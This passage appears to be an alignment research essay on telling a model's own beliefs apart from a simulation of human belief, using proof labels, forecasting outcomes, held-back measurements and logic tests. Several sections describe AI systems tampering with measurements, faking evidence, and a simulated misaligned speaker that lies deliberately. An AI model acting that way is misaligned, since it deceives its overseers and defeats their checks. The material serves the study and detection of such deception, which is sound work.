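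The first two cases are especially useful together because experts were wrong in opposite directions. A candidate that always predicts a faster method would be right about whole numbers but wrong about matrices. But a candidate that guesses at random would still match all three clear labels one time in eight. Asking whether the exponent is above 2, 2.1 and 2.2 wouldn't help much, because the same fact answers all three questions.

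A label also separates the model-belief feature from the human-belief feature better when people were more confident of the wrong answer. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions about the exponent as coming down to a sense of how the world should be, so a human-belief feature might give those opinions only moderate probabilities. Suppose the model-belief feature gives the proved answer a probability of 90%. The label then favours the model-belief feature by only 3 to 1 if the human-belief feature gives that answer 30%, but by 90 to 1 if people were so sure of the opposite that the human-belief feature gives it 1%.

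It is unclear whether anyone has tested a truth probe on any of these results. Mallen, Canavan and their colleagues ran their experiments earlier, and only OpenAI can record the activations of the internal model behind the October release.

### When a label is useful

A label can favour the model-belief feature only if the model knows the answer without seeing the proof, and this condition is hard to meet. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the model solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems. A model that needs hours to find an answer probably doesn't represent it from reading the question alone. At that point it may believe what the experts believed, and then both features contradict the label.

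A researcher could instead let the model work on the problem and then record its activations. But the argument would then be part of the text, so a feature that tracks what a reader would conclude from the text might change too. If the feature tracks unaided readers, however, it might still indicate doubt after the model is convinced, because people find these arguments so hard to follow. Harvey spent two weeks on the paper about whole numbers and understood only a small fraction of it, while Fable seemed to understand all of it within minutes.

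Labels from machine-checked proofs can count against a feature that tracks what people believed before the proof. But the strongest version of the human-belief feature tracks what people would conclude with a proof checker such as Lean. Those people would check the proof and accept it, so if the model can work out what they would conclude, this feature matches every such label.

The result also has to be newer than the model's training data. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts how mathematicians believed for millennia that the schoolbook method was the fastest, until a student found a faster one in 1960. That answer is useless as a label today because people and models have learned it, and the labels from 2026 will become useless in the same way. Hints can appear before the full answer. OpenAI had an upper bound below 2.258 for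 the matrix exponent in late September, and other researchers then showed that the method behind the 9/4 bound could not give a lower one. A model trained on those results might have guessed 9/4 before November.

These two conditions conflict, because a model old enough not to have seen the answer is probably too weak to know it, and a newer one may have read it. The best time to record activations is just before publication, from the model that found the proof, and only that model's developer can do this.

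Finally, the human-belief feature has to predict a different answer. Researchers should establish this from statements made before the proof, because people may misremember what they expected. But if they use only questions that experts got wrong, the human-belief feature is guaranteed to fail on all of them. A candidate that answers at random would then beat it, and one that always contradicts experts would score 100%. Results such as L = BPL are useful controls, since the contrarian candidate gets them wrong. It would be better still to select open problems on which the candidates already disagree and use whichever ones a proof later settles, whether or not the experts were right.

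### From mathematics to other claims

The main objection to these labels is that a candidate may be right about mathematics and still follow human belief about everything else. If m(q) and h(q) are again the answers of the model-belief and human-belief features, the troublesome candidate is

c(q) = m(q) if q is about mathematics, and h(q) otherwise.

It matches every label from a proof that m matches, so by the equal-score argument no number of these labels can separate the two.

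A fairly natural feature could behave in the same way as this candidate, even though the candidate may look contrived. One example is whether a careful person would accept a statement after seeing the best available evidence. In mathematics that evidence can be a proof, so the feature agrees with the truth wherever the model knows of a proof. In the vault example from the original report on eliciting latent knowledge, the evidence is a video, and the feature is wrong whenever someone has tampered with the camera convincingly.

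The reply relies on easy-to-hard generalization, the idea that a direction tracking truth where people can check it may also track truth where they can't. Probes that Poulis, Canavan and their colleagues trained on simple arithmetic or number comparisons also worked on some questions outside mathematics, which is some evidence for this. But people knew the answers to both the training and the test questions, so a direction that tracks human belief could have transferred just as well.

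The two-stage procedure gives some protection against mixed candidates. The researcher fixes the list of candidates before using the labels, so a mixed candidate can win only if the search returned one. The researcher can then compare the winner with the rejected human-belief candidate on questions outside mathematics, which requires no labels. If the two differ on many of these questions, the winner doesn't simply match human belief there, although it could still be wrong. If they agree on nearly all of them, either the model shares people's beliefs on those subjects or the winner is a mixed candidate, and the researcher can't tell which from mathematical labels.

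### An experiment to measure the transfer

Researchers could measure the transfer with a weaker stand-in for human belief, such as the beliefs of the general public, and treat specialists' settled answers as the truth.

1. Collect questions from mathematics and several other subjects for which surveys show what the public believes. Include some that the public gets wrong and some that it gets right, and keep those that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.
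2. Run the unsupervised search without labels. Then use a separate set of labelled questions to check that the list contains both a candidate that follows the public and one that follows the truth. Otherwise the experiment can't test the choice between them.
3. Choose a candidate using only the mathematical labels.
4. Score it on questions outside mathematics where the public and the specialists disagree.

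The researchers would compare this score with two others on the same questions. One is the score of the candidate that follows the public, and the other is that of a candidate chosen with labels from the non-mathematical subjects, using separate questions. The share of the possible improvement that transfers is

T = (a_maths − a_public) / (a_other − a_public).

Suppose the candidate that follows the public is right on 25% of the test questions, the one chosen with non-mathematical labels on 85%, and the one chosen with mathematical labels on 70%. Then T = (70 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 45/60, or 75%. With 200 test questions, the margin of error on the 70% is about 6 percentage points. One search could give an unusually good or bad list, so the researchers should average T over many searches, prompts and models.

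They should also vary how far the labels are from the test subjects, for example by choosing the candidate with labels from program outputs, then from physics, then from medicine. If T is high only when the labels are close to the test subjects, labels from proofs would be a poor basis for trusting a probe on questions about a vault.

A high T would not settle the harder case of well-informed people, who make fewer and subtler mistakes than the public. Testing the transfer in that case requires questions outside mathematics on which experts turned out to be wrong.

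## Trusted labels from later events and new experiments

Outside mathematics, events that haven't happened yet can supply labels that contradict expert belief. If nearly every economist expects a central bank to cut interest rates in March and it leaves them unchanged, the outcome counts against a feature that tracks what well-informed people believed in February. Nobody could have supplied that label in February, so a model trained by then could not have read it.

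### A forecasting protocol

The researcher commits to the candidates first, then lets events decide between them.

1. Freeze the model and the list of candidates, including each one's prompt, layer, sign and scale.
2. Collect yes-or-no questions about future events, each with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Keep those to which the candidates give clearly different probabilities.
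3. Record every candidate's probability for each question. On the same day, ask well-informed people for theirs.
4. Wait for the closing dates, and have someone who hasn't seen the probabilities decide the answers.
5. Score the whole batch, including questions where nothing happened.

People's forecasts can be used to check whether the human-belief candidate tracks what people expected. Without this check, the candidate might lose only because it measured human belief poorly. If the model receives news articles with each question, the people should get the same articles.

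Each answer multiplies the odds between two candidates by a likelihood ratio. If candidate A gives "Yes" a probability of a and candidate B gives it b, the ratio in A's favour is a/b for a "Yes" and (1 − a)/(1 − b) for a "No". With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, these ratios are 1.4 and 0.6. In base-2 logarithms, a "Yes" is 0.49 bits of evidence for A, and a "No" is 0.74 bits against it.

Suppose A is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. The average evidence per question is then

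0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which requires about 36 questions. Halving the gap between the candidates' probabilities roughly quadruples that number.

| A's probability (B gives 50%) | Average bits per question | Questions for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 16 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 150 |
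| 55% | 0.0072 | 600 |

These are averages. After 36 questions at 70%, there is only about an even chance that the odds have reached 20 to 1, and a 90% chance takes about 95 questions. The researcher can check the odds after every answer and stop when they reach 20 to 1. If B's probabilities are correct and the questions are independent, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 in A's favour is at most 5%.

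The calculation depends heavily on calibration. If the events to which A gives 70% happen only 60% of the time, the average evidence for A is very slightly negative. A is more informative than B about these events, but its overconfidence cancels the advantage. A probe's scale is partly arbitrary, so miscalibration could easily eliminate the right candidate. The researcher should therefore rescale each candidate on already resolved questions before freezing it, and include those questions in the label count.

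### How well AI systems forecast

An outcome can favour the model's belief over human belief only if the model forecasts better than people on at least some questions. Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

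Other comparisons between AI and human forecasters are also close. On August 20, 2026, an AI program led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs, and AI programs held five of the top ten places, according to Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time one had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

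Choosing between candidate truth features is hard when their scores are nearly equal. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The evidence that n questions provide for one candidate over another is n times the difference between their average logarithmic scores. On yes-or-no questions, a Metaculus point is a hundredth of a natural-logarithm unit, or about 0.014 bits. If two candidates differed by 0.26 points, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,150 questions. If they differed by 20 points, 15 questions would be enough, but in 2025 those 15 questions would have favoured the professional forecasters.

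There is some reason to expect the model's own belief to score better than the professionals' view. A model that represents what professionals expect can use their view as evidence. If it gives a different probability, and that probability is calibrated given all the information the model has, its belief should score at least as well as theirs on average. Real models may not combine evidence this well, though. Even if the average scores are equal, each may do much better than the other on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that AI has an advantage on questions about data series, where base rates matter, while one-off events call for more judgment. A researcher could score the two kinds of question separately, provided they fix the split before the answers are known.

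All these contests score the final forecasts of whole systems, many of which search the web and combine several models, so they don't show how two features inside one model would compare.

### Probes scored on forecasting questions

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the protocol by scoring internal probes. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to forecast, and gave it questions about news events, usually with several articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the answer was right.

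The best-calibrated probe was no better than the model's stated probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.756 against 0.758, where guessing gives 0.5). But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. Calibration improved more for two other models. For one of them, using activations also seemed to rank answers better, but after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer, the remaining improvement could have been due to chance.

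Probes that read the activations before the model started reasoning did about as well at ranking. A researcher can therefore record a candidate's forecast before the model writes an argument that might change it. The probes also responded to evidence. When the researchers removed a real article or added a misleading one, a probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's forecast in 84% of cases.

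The researchers trained these probes on thousands of past forecasts with known results, rather than finding them through an unsupervised search for truth. They used questions that had already resolved, and they didn't look for a rival feature that tracked what people expected. No study seems to have run the full protocol on candidates found without labels.

Researchers can also train the model itself on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a model's forecasts kept improving as it trained on resolved events. This training changes the model's beliefs, so researchers then have to repeat the search for candidates.

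### Leaks, shared causes and early answers

Because waiting for outcomes takes months, most researchers test forecasters on past events and try to limit them to what was known beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can fail. A developer's stated cutoff date for training data is only a guideline. One version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 did not give the date when asked when the American and Chinese presidents met that year. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly answered November 15, although it might have guessed this from earlier reports. A model's release date is a much safer limit. Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American elections.

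According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), just telling a model to ignore knowledge from after a given date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify that knowledge.

A leaked outcome is as useless as a long-published proof for labeling truth features, because people have learned it too. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem, but the model can still copy people's published forecasts. If it has adopted the market's probability as its own, there is no separate belief to find.

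Shared causes are harder to avoid. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who simply assumed the right winner would have done well on all of them. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 36 questions are worth 8, and no number of questions is worth more than 10. Adding questions about the same few months therefore soon stops helping. The researcher needs unrelated subjects and several separate periods.

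Scoring candidates on questions that resolve early can even favour the wrong one. Suppose a researcher asks whether each of 100 events will happen within ten years, and each has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about three have happened and their questions resolve "Yes", while the other 97 remain open. The three resolved questions favour a candidate that gave each event 90% over one that correctly gave each 30%, by a likelihood ratio of 27 to 1. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring. That removes the bias towards "Yes" but leaves only short-range questions, and a candidate that answers those correctly may still be wrong about longer-range ones.

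Recorded outcomes are also sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated method. A single error can greatly lower the score of a confident candidate. If A gives an event 99.9%, B gives it 90%, and it happens but is recorded as not happening, the odds shift against A by a factor of 100. It would take about 44 events correctly recorded as happening, at the same probabilities, to undo this. Capping all probabilities at, say, 2% and 98% limits the effect.

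### Experiments run to settle a disagreement

A researcher can also run an experiment to test a factual claim on which two candidates disagree, instead of waiting for events. The researcher can choose the questions with the largest disagreements, and the results of separate experiments have fewer causes in common than news events do. Experiments help only if the model can predict at least some results better than experts.

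In neuroscience, models seem able to predict experimental results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* introduces BrainBench, which presents two versions of a journal abstract, one with the real result and one with a plausible but different result. The task is to pick the real one. A later study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 pairs with false versions written by GPT-4, because the gap between people and models was smaller on these than on pairs altered by experts. The models were still clearly better than the 171 neuroscientists who took part. The test is easier than forecasting an experiment from scratch, since one of the two results is always right.

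Results from social science are also encouraging. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. But the model was predicting what people would say, so its success doesn't show that it knows something about the world that people don't.

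Language models may need training on labeled examples before they can use their information about AI research to predict results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Untuned models did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. After training on 6,000 earlier comparisons, GPT-4.1 with the same tool was right on 77% of the full test set. On 45 comparisons in language processing, it was right on 29 (64.4%), and the majority view of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few comparisons, the margin is uncertain. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects, which it could not have read about. An unsupervised search on the untuned model might have found no useful candidate for these questions.

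More recent models do better without such training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 269 changes to machine-learning programs. For each change, five models received the code and the current score and predicted the new score. In 82% of cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. The weakest did so in 69%. If a candidate gave calibrated probabilities of 82% and its rival gave 50%, about 14 experiments would produce odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

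Real rivals would probably do better than 50%. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and people could presumably have recognised many of these, though the study included no human forecasters. Every model also underestimated large effects on the score. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations. A candidate read from that model's activations might therefore need rescaling.

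Performance varies a lot between fields and tasks. Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variation on one of the eight tasks and 39% on another. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 experimental results from physics, biology and chemistry, and found fundamental limits on both the models' accuracy and how far researchers could rely on their predictions. It therefore makes sense to check that a model can predict a given kind of experiment before paying for dozens of those experiments.

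### Measurements held back

An experiment can also reveal whether someone has tampered with the evidence. In the vault example, a researcher could put a scale under the pedestal and hide its readings from the model, the people and the AI that runs the vault. If a thief leaves a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the scale's reading would contradict a feature that tracks what people would conclude from the video. The scale has to stay secret because an AI that knew about it could search for plans that fake its reading too.

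*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this problem into four datasets. The simplest consists of short programs in which the vault is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the list, and three measurements then record its greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock, a piece of shiny glass or a rewritten print function makes the measurements look right.

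Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones without using any true answers from the untrusted part. In a fake success, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone.

In the vault dataset, 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted training programs falsify all three measurements, and 500 falsify shine and description but not hardness. Suppose the researcher holds back hardness, so people see only shine and description. People would wrongly conclude that the diamond is safe in all 2,500 of these programs, and the hardness measurement would reveal the mistake in 500, or 20%. Those 500 labels would easily separate the human-belief feature from one that tracks the diamond. In the other 2,000 programs, however, the hardness reading supports the human-belief feature,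 so if the researcher added up all the labels, that feature would wrongly win by four to one. The held-out measurement is useful only if tampering rarely falsifies it, or if the researcher counts only the cases where it contradicts the visible measurements.

Roger and colleagues tested several techniques, including one that uses such contradictions. It trains a probe to distinguish programs whose measurements disagree from trusted programs whose measurements agree, in the hope that the probe will also detect tampering that falsifies every measurement. On the vault programs, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines. On stories about an AI that might fake its profits, the contradiction probe did best but was far from perfect, and some other techniques tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On judging whether a program was correct, no technique came close to a model trained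 on the true answers. The researchers also used true answers to decide which techniques to feature, so the results depended partly on labels.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later applied their method of selective disagreement to the same benchmark and achieved competitive results without using the measurements from the untrusted part. This is encouraging for cases where those measurements are unreliable, but the benchmark used kinds of tampering that people had designed and could check.

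### What people will come to see

Outcomes can rule out a feature that tracks what people believe today, but not one that tracks what people will believe later. The label is the answer people record after a question's closing date, so a feature that predicts that answer perfectly would match every label, including the wrong ones. Such a feature is the human simulator from the original report, with access to evidence that people don't have yet.

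The label stays wrong if people never discover their mistake, as when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that passes every later inspection. Held-out measurements have the same limit, because a feature could predict what people will conclude after also seeing those measurements.

Corrections partly solve this problem. For example, a company may announce that a drug trial succeeded, only for a reanalysis a year later to find that it failed. The later finding is evidence against a feature that predicts the first announcement. If researchers eventually overturned 2% of first reports, 1,000 resolved questions would yield 20 such labels, but these would help only if the model had foreseen the corrections. They also wouldn't rule out a feature that predicts what people eventually conclude, because it would match all 20.

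Later events may never settle some important claims, such as whether a witness who has since died was lying, or whether a patient would have survived with a different treatment. Forecasting labels help with such claims only if a direction that predicts events also separates true from false claims about things nobody will observe. Researchers could test part of this by choosing a candidate using forecasts and then scoring it on historical questions that newly opened archives later settle.

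## Telling candidates apart by confidence and logic

Burns hoped to identify the model-belief feature without labels by checking how confident and logically consistent each candidate's answers are. Such tests would be most useful for claims that no proof or later event will settle.

### Burns's confidence test

Burns first considered a future model whose only truth-like features are the model-belief and human-belief features. A researcher who has found both needs one more bit of information to tell which is which. Burns suggested asking questions that the model can answer but people can't, an idea he credited to the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. On these questions, the human-belief feature should give "Yes" a probability of about 50%, while the model-belief feature should give it one close to 0 or 100%.

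Here is an invented example with two candidates, A and B.

| Question | A's probability of "Yes" | B's probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Of two compounds nobody has made, does the first melt at a higher temperature? | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Of two unpublished experiments, did the first find the larger effect? | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Of two new protein variants, is the first more stable? | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Of two untested programs, will the first finish sooner? | 0.45 | 0.04 |
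| Is the diamond in the video still on its pedestal? | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Confidence can be measured as |2p − 1|, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at certainty. On the first four questions, A averages 0.05 and B averages 0.89. If one of the two is the model-belief feature, it must be B. The researcher can then use B on the last question, where A and B disagree with about equal confidence. The researcher still needs another way to determine the sign, because B and its reverse are equally confident.

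A commenter on Burns's post objected that a model's simulation of people could be confident too, especially where people think they have all the relevant evidence but someone has deceived them, as in the diamond question. Burns replied that the tester can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work, but worried that during tests a deceptive model might represent only what a person would believe. In that case no candidate would be confident on the first four questions, which would at least be a warning.

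### Choosing questions nobody has an opinion on

Burns's reply seems right about ordinary human belief, but the questions need to be chosen carefully. People with no information about a question shouldn't always give a probability of 50%. Only about one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime, so someone who knows nothing else about such a number should still be over 99% confident that it isn't prime. Comparisons in random order, like the first four above, avoid this problem. People can also have strong opinions about things they can't predict. The experts who did no better than guessing at which of two AI research ideas would work may not have felt that they were guessing. A researcher should therefore ask people for probabilities first and keep the questions where their answers are close to 50%.

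The reply is much weaker against a feature that tracks what well-informed people with good tools would conclude. For example, nobody has an opinion about the factors of an arbitrary seven-digit number, but this feature would be confident about them. As with labels from factoring, the researcher needs questions that the model can answer and well-equipped people can't. Unless the researcher gives people the tools and lets them try, it's hard to be sure that they can't answer a question. If the tools include the model's explanations, few such questions may be left.

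The arbitrary scale of a linear probe is a problem here too. Multiplying a probe's weights and constant by 20, for example, turns a probability of 55% into 98%, and the confidence term in CCS encourages this kind of scaling. The researcher should at least measure confidence relative to questions that people have settled. One way is to divide the average size of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on the open questions by the average size on the settled ones. Scaling the probe multiplies both averages by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

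Current probes give little reason to trust confidence as a sign of knowledge. None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested reliably gave middling scores to political questions without a factual answer. People do have opinions on those questions, so this wasn't quite Burns's test, but it shows that a probe can be confident even when there is no fact to know. This may be partly because an ordinary probe has only two categories. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a linear probe with three: true, false and neither. It outperformed existing probes across sixteen models and three datasets, and the results showed that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites. A researcher could use a probe like this to discard questions that the model represents as neither true nor false, then compare the candidates' confidence on the rest.

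Two candidates could also read the same belief but differ in calibration, and so in confidence. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found a similar difference between probes and the same model's stated answers. The probes were often more accurate, but in many cases this was because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they had a larger share of correct, confident ones.

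No study seems to have run the confidence test on a model-belief and a human-belief candidate. A weaker version looks feasible with data from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The dataset has statements for 15 historical personas, including true and false claims about the modern world that someone like Darwin could not have known about. A truth feature should give confident answers on these claims, while a feature for what Darwin would believe should give uncertain answers on many of them. However, the researcher would first have to find the Darwin feature, and would already know the answers to all the questions.

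### Stricter logic

CCS requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. One reply to Burns's post suggested comparing candidates on implication too. A candidate that labels P and "if P then Q" as true should also label Q as true. The same goes for "and", "or" and the other rules of logic.

Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team that included Walter Laurito and Alex Mennen, put this into a general framework for finding concepts in a model by their relations. The researcher writes down relations that the concept should satisfy, turns each into a penalty, and searches for a feature with a low weighted sum of penalties. CCS is the special case with two relations, consistency and confidence. A trusted label is just one more relation, such as t("2 + 2 = 4") = 1, where t is the feature's output. For implication, Hänni proposed

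min(t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0,

which means that a feature can't accept the first two statements and reject the third.

This rule works for definite answers but can penalise reasonable uncertainty. Suppose a candidate gives P and "if P then Q" 0.7 each, and Q 0.4. The minimum is 0.6, a large violation. But if "if P then Q" means "P is false or Q is true", the three probabilities are compatible, because P and Q could both be true with probability 0.4, only P with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.3. Hänni recognised that extending the rule to intermediate values was a problem, and described another version in which the outputs have to fit a single probability distribution. In that version, Q must get at least t(P) + t(if P then Q) − 1, which is 0.4 here.

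The probabilistic version also helps with the confidence test. Suppose a candidate assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to a building being under 200 metres tall, from 200 to 300, and over 300. These correctly sum to 1. If the candidate's log-odds were three times as large, the probabilities would be about 0.02, 0.07 and 0.50, which sum to 0.59. The probabilities of each statement and its negation would still sum to 1, so the consistency term in CCS would not change. A researcher could rescale every candidate's log-odds until probabilities like these sum to 1 before comparing the candidates' confidence.

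Logic alone can't show which of two coherent sets of answers is true. A candidate that labels "cats are mammals" false and "Paris is in France" true is coherent if it also labels the two claims false when joined by "and" and true when joined by "or". Any answers to logically unrelated questions can be extended to coherent answers about every combination of them. So the test can favour the model-belief feature only if its rivals are less consistent. Hänni made a related point about the whole framework, that a search with too few relations finds something else that satisfies them, while one with too many may look for something the model doesn't contain.

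### Are a model's own beliefs more consistent?

The reply that proposed the implication test gave two reasons to expect this. If a model knows more than people, its beliefs about the same claims should contain fewer contradictions than theirs. It also has less reason to use computation to remove contradictions from a view it is only simulating, much as people find it easier to stay consistent when telling the truth than when lying.

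The role-playing study offers some support. Sturgeon and colleagues had a model state a false belief from its persona's era, then asked a question whose answer depended on that belief. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned from the belief only 34.5% of the time. With a more thorough kind of character training, the figure was 70.1%, so a simulated view doesn't have to be shallow. Both figures also measure only what the model wrote, and a feature that tracks human belief may be more coherent than what a persona says.

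In the blog-post task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong. A feature that tracks the judgments of careful people with good tools should also be highly consistent.

A feature that tracks majority opinion might do worse on tests of logical consistency. Suppose one person accepts P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Most accept P and most accept Q, but most reject "P and Q". A test on yes-or-no answers would catch this contradiction, but it would also wrongly penalise a coherent model that is 67% sure of each claim and 33% sure of both. The probabilistic test would pass that model, but it would also pass a feature that reports the share of people who accept each claim, because those shares are also 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for both.

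Farquhar and colleagues don't expect even a very capable model to have mostly coherent probabilities, since computing them is intractable in general. They also expect such a model to simulate other highly capable agents, whose beliefs could be as consistent as its own. Another commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs of its own, because everything it represents is a simulation of the people who write text. On that view, the closest thing to a feature for the model's beliefs would be an average of human opinion.

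### Experiments with compound sentences

Nobody had run the new experiments suggested by the framework when Hänni described it. The closest later test used answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, alone and joined in pairs by "and" or "or". On Llama 3 70B, CCS probes trained on single answers were 76% accurate on single answers, 75% on "and" sentences and 61% on "or" sentences. Random directions scored 65%, 57% and 55%, and supervised probes scored about 97% on all three. CCS results were similar on Llama 2 70B. CCS may have been less accurate on "or" sentences because "or" can also mean "one but not both".

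This test measured accuracy, and a probe can be 75% accurate on both single and joined answers even if its answers often contradict each other. The test also didn't compare rival truth-like features, so it doesn't show whether the model's own beliefs are the more consistent ones.

The model's trouble with compound sentences may also cause contradictions. According to *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, language models often fail on "and", "or" and "neither" even when they judge each part correctly. Junias and Pacheco (2026) found that models did reasonably well on "and", moderately on "or", and much worse on questions with negation. The first study splits each compound into parts and has a separate program combine the answers. This improves the answers, but it can't be used to test a candidate because the program guarantees that the answers are coherent.

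It may be better to use implications between simple statements. If a building is over 300 metres tall, it is over 200 metres tall, so the first claim should never get the higher probability. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applies a similar test to pairs in which a premise implies a hypothesis. A probe shouldn't give the hypothesis a higher probability after text that denies the premise than after text that affirms it. The comparison also helps show whether a candidate tracks what the text asserts or the model's own view of the premise, since only in the first case should its answer change when the text denies the premise.

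### Using "and" to fix the sign

Logic is more clearly useful for choosing between a probe and its opposite. Burns and colleagues suggested using contradictions, which join a statement to its negation with "and". Joining the two with "or" also works, because the result must be true. Reversing every answer of a perfect truth probe makes its answers for statements joined by "and" follow the rule for "or".

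*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised. The probe doesn't have to be very good at compound sentences. If it independently puts each contradiction on the correct side with probability 75%, the majority of nine contradictions gives the right sign about 95% of the time.

The errors may well not be independent, though. These sentences all contain "and" and are all odd things to write, so a probe that responds to either property could give the same wrong sign nine times. Joining pairs of unrelated statements with "and" provides a control. If the probe puts both statements on the same side, the joined sentence should land there too. If it puts them on different sides, the joined sentence should land on the same side for every pair, and that side is the false one. A probe that responds only to "and" would fail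 the first check.

### A speaker that lies on purpose

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system could be as knowledgeable, confident and logically consistent as the model itself, so neither earlier test would exclude it. Burns sketched a third test based on where the two candidates disagree. If the model's own beliefs are correct, these disagreements occur exactly where the misaligned system says something false. He hypothesised that researchers could make the model's simulation of this system keep track of its lies. It should then be easier to predict the disagreements from the simulated misaligned system's internal representations than from the honest one's.

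To run the test, a researcher could give the model one prompt for each speaker, record the activations on the same questions, and train a classifier on each set of activations to predict where the candidates disagree. If speaker A's classifier ranks a random disagreement above a random agreement 90% of the time and speaker B's does so only 65% of the time, A is probably the liar. The test needs no correct answers, but it does need a separate set of activations for each candidate, and two candidates from a single run of the model share one set.

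There seems to be no published experiment on this test, and the role-playing study gives mixed evidence about its main assumption. When a prompt led the model to voice a persona's false beliefs, the truth probe's readings changed little, so the model probably still represented the claims as false while asserting them. Results differed for models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. In the Llama version, readings for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones, compared with only 0.05 for false period beliefs after the persona fine-tuning. A misaligned speaker that partly believes its own false claims would show weaker signs of lying.

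The comparison can also fail when the speaker lies deliberately but only about one subject, such as the AI's own plans, because both classifiers can then predict the disagreements by recognising the subject. The researcher should therefore compare lies with truthful answers on the same subject. An honest speaker that knows what a liar would say may also represent where the liar would lie. The test does not help rule out the human-belief feature, because people who are sincerely mistaken are not keeping track of any lies.

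## Testing which candidate the model uses

The tests so far have mostly compared the candidates' answers. A researcher can also change a candidate's value inside the model while it runs and see what else changes. This may distinguish two candidates that agree on every labelled question, because the model may use only one of them to produce its output.

### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention adds a direction. The researcher scales the candidate's direction to length 1 (call the result d), runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation h with

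h + αd

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. A positive α pushes the activation towards "true" and a negative one towards "false". If the model uses the feature, its output should change to match.

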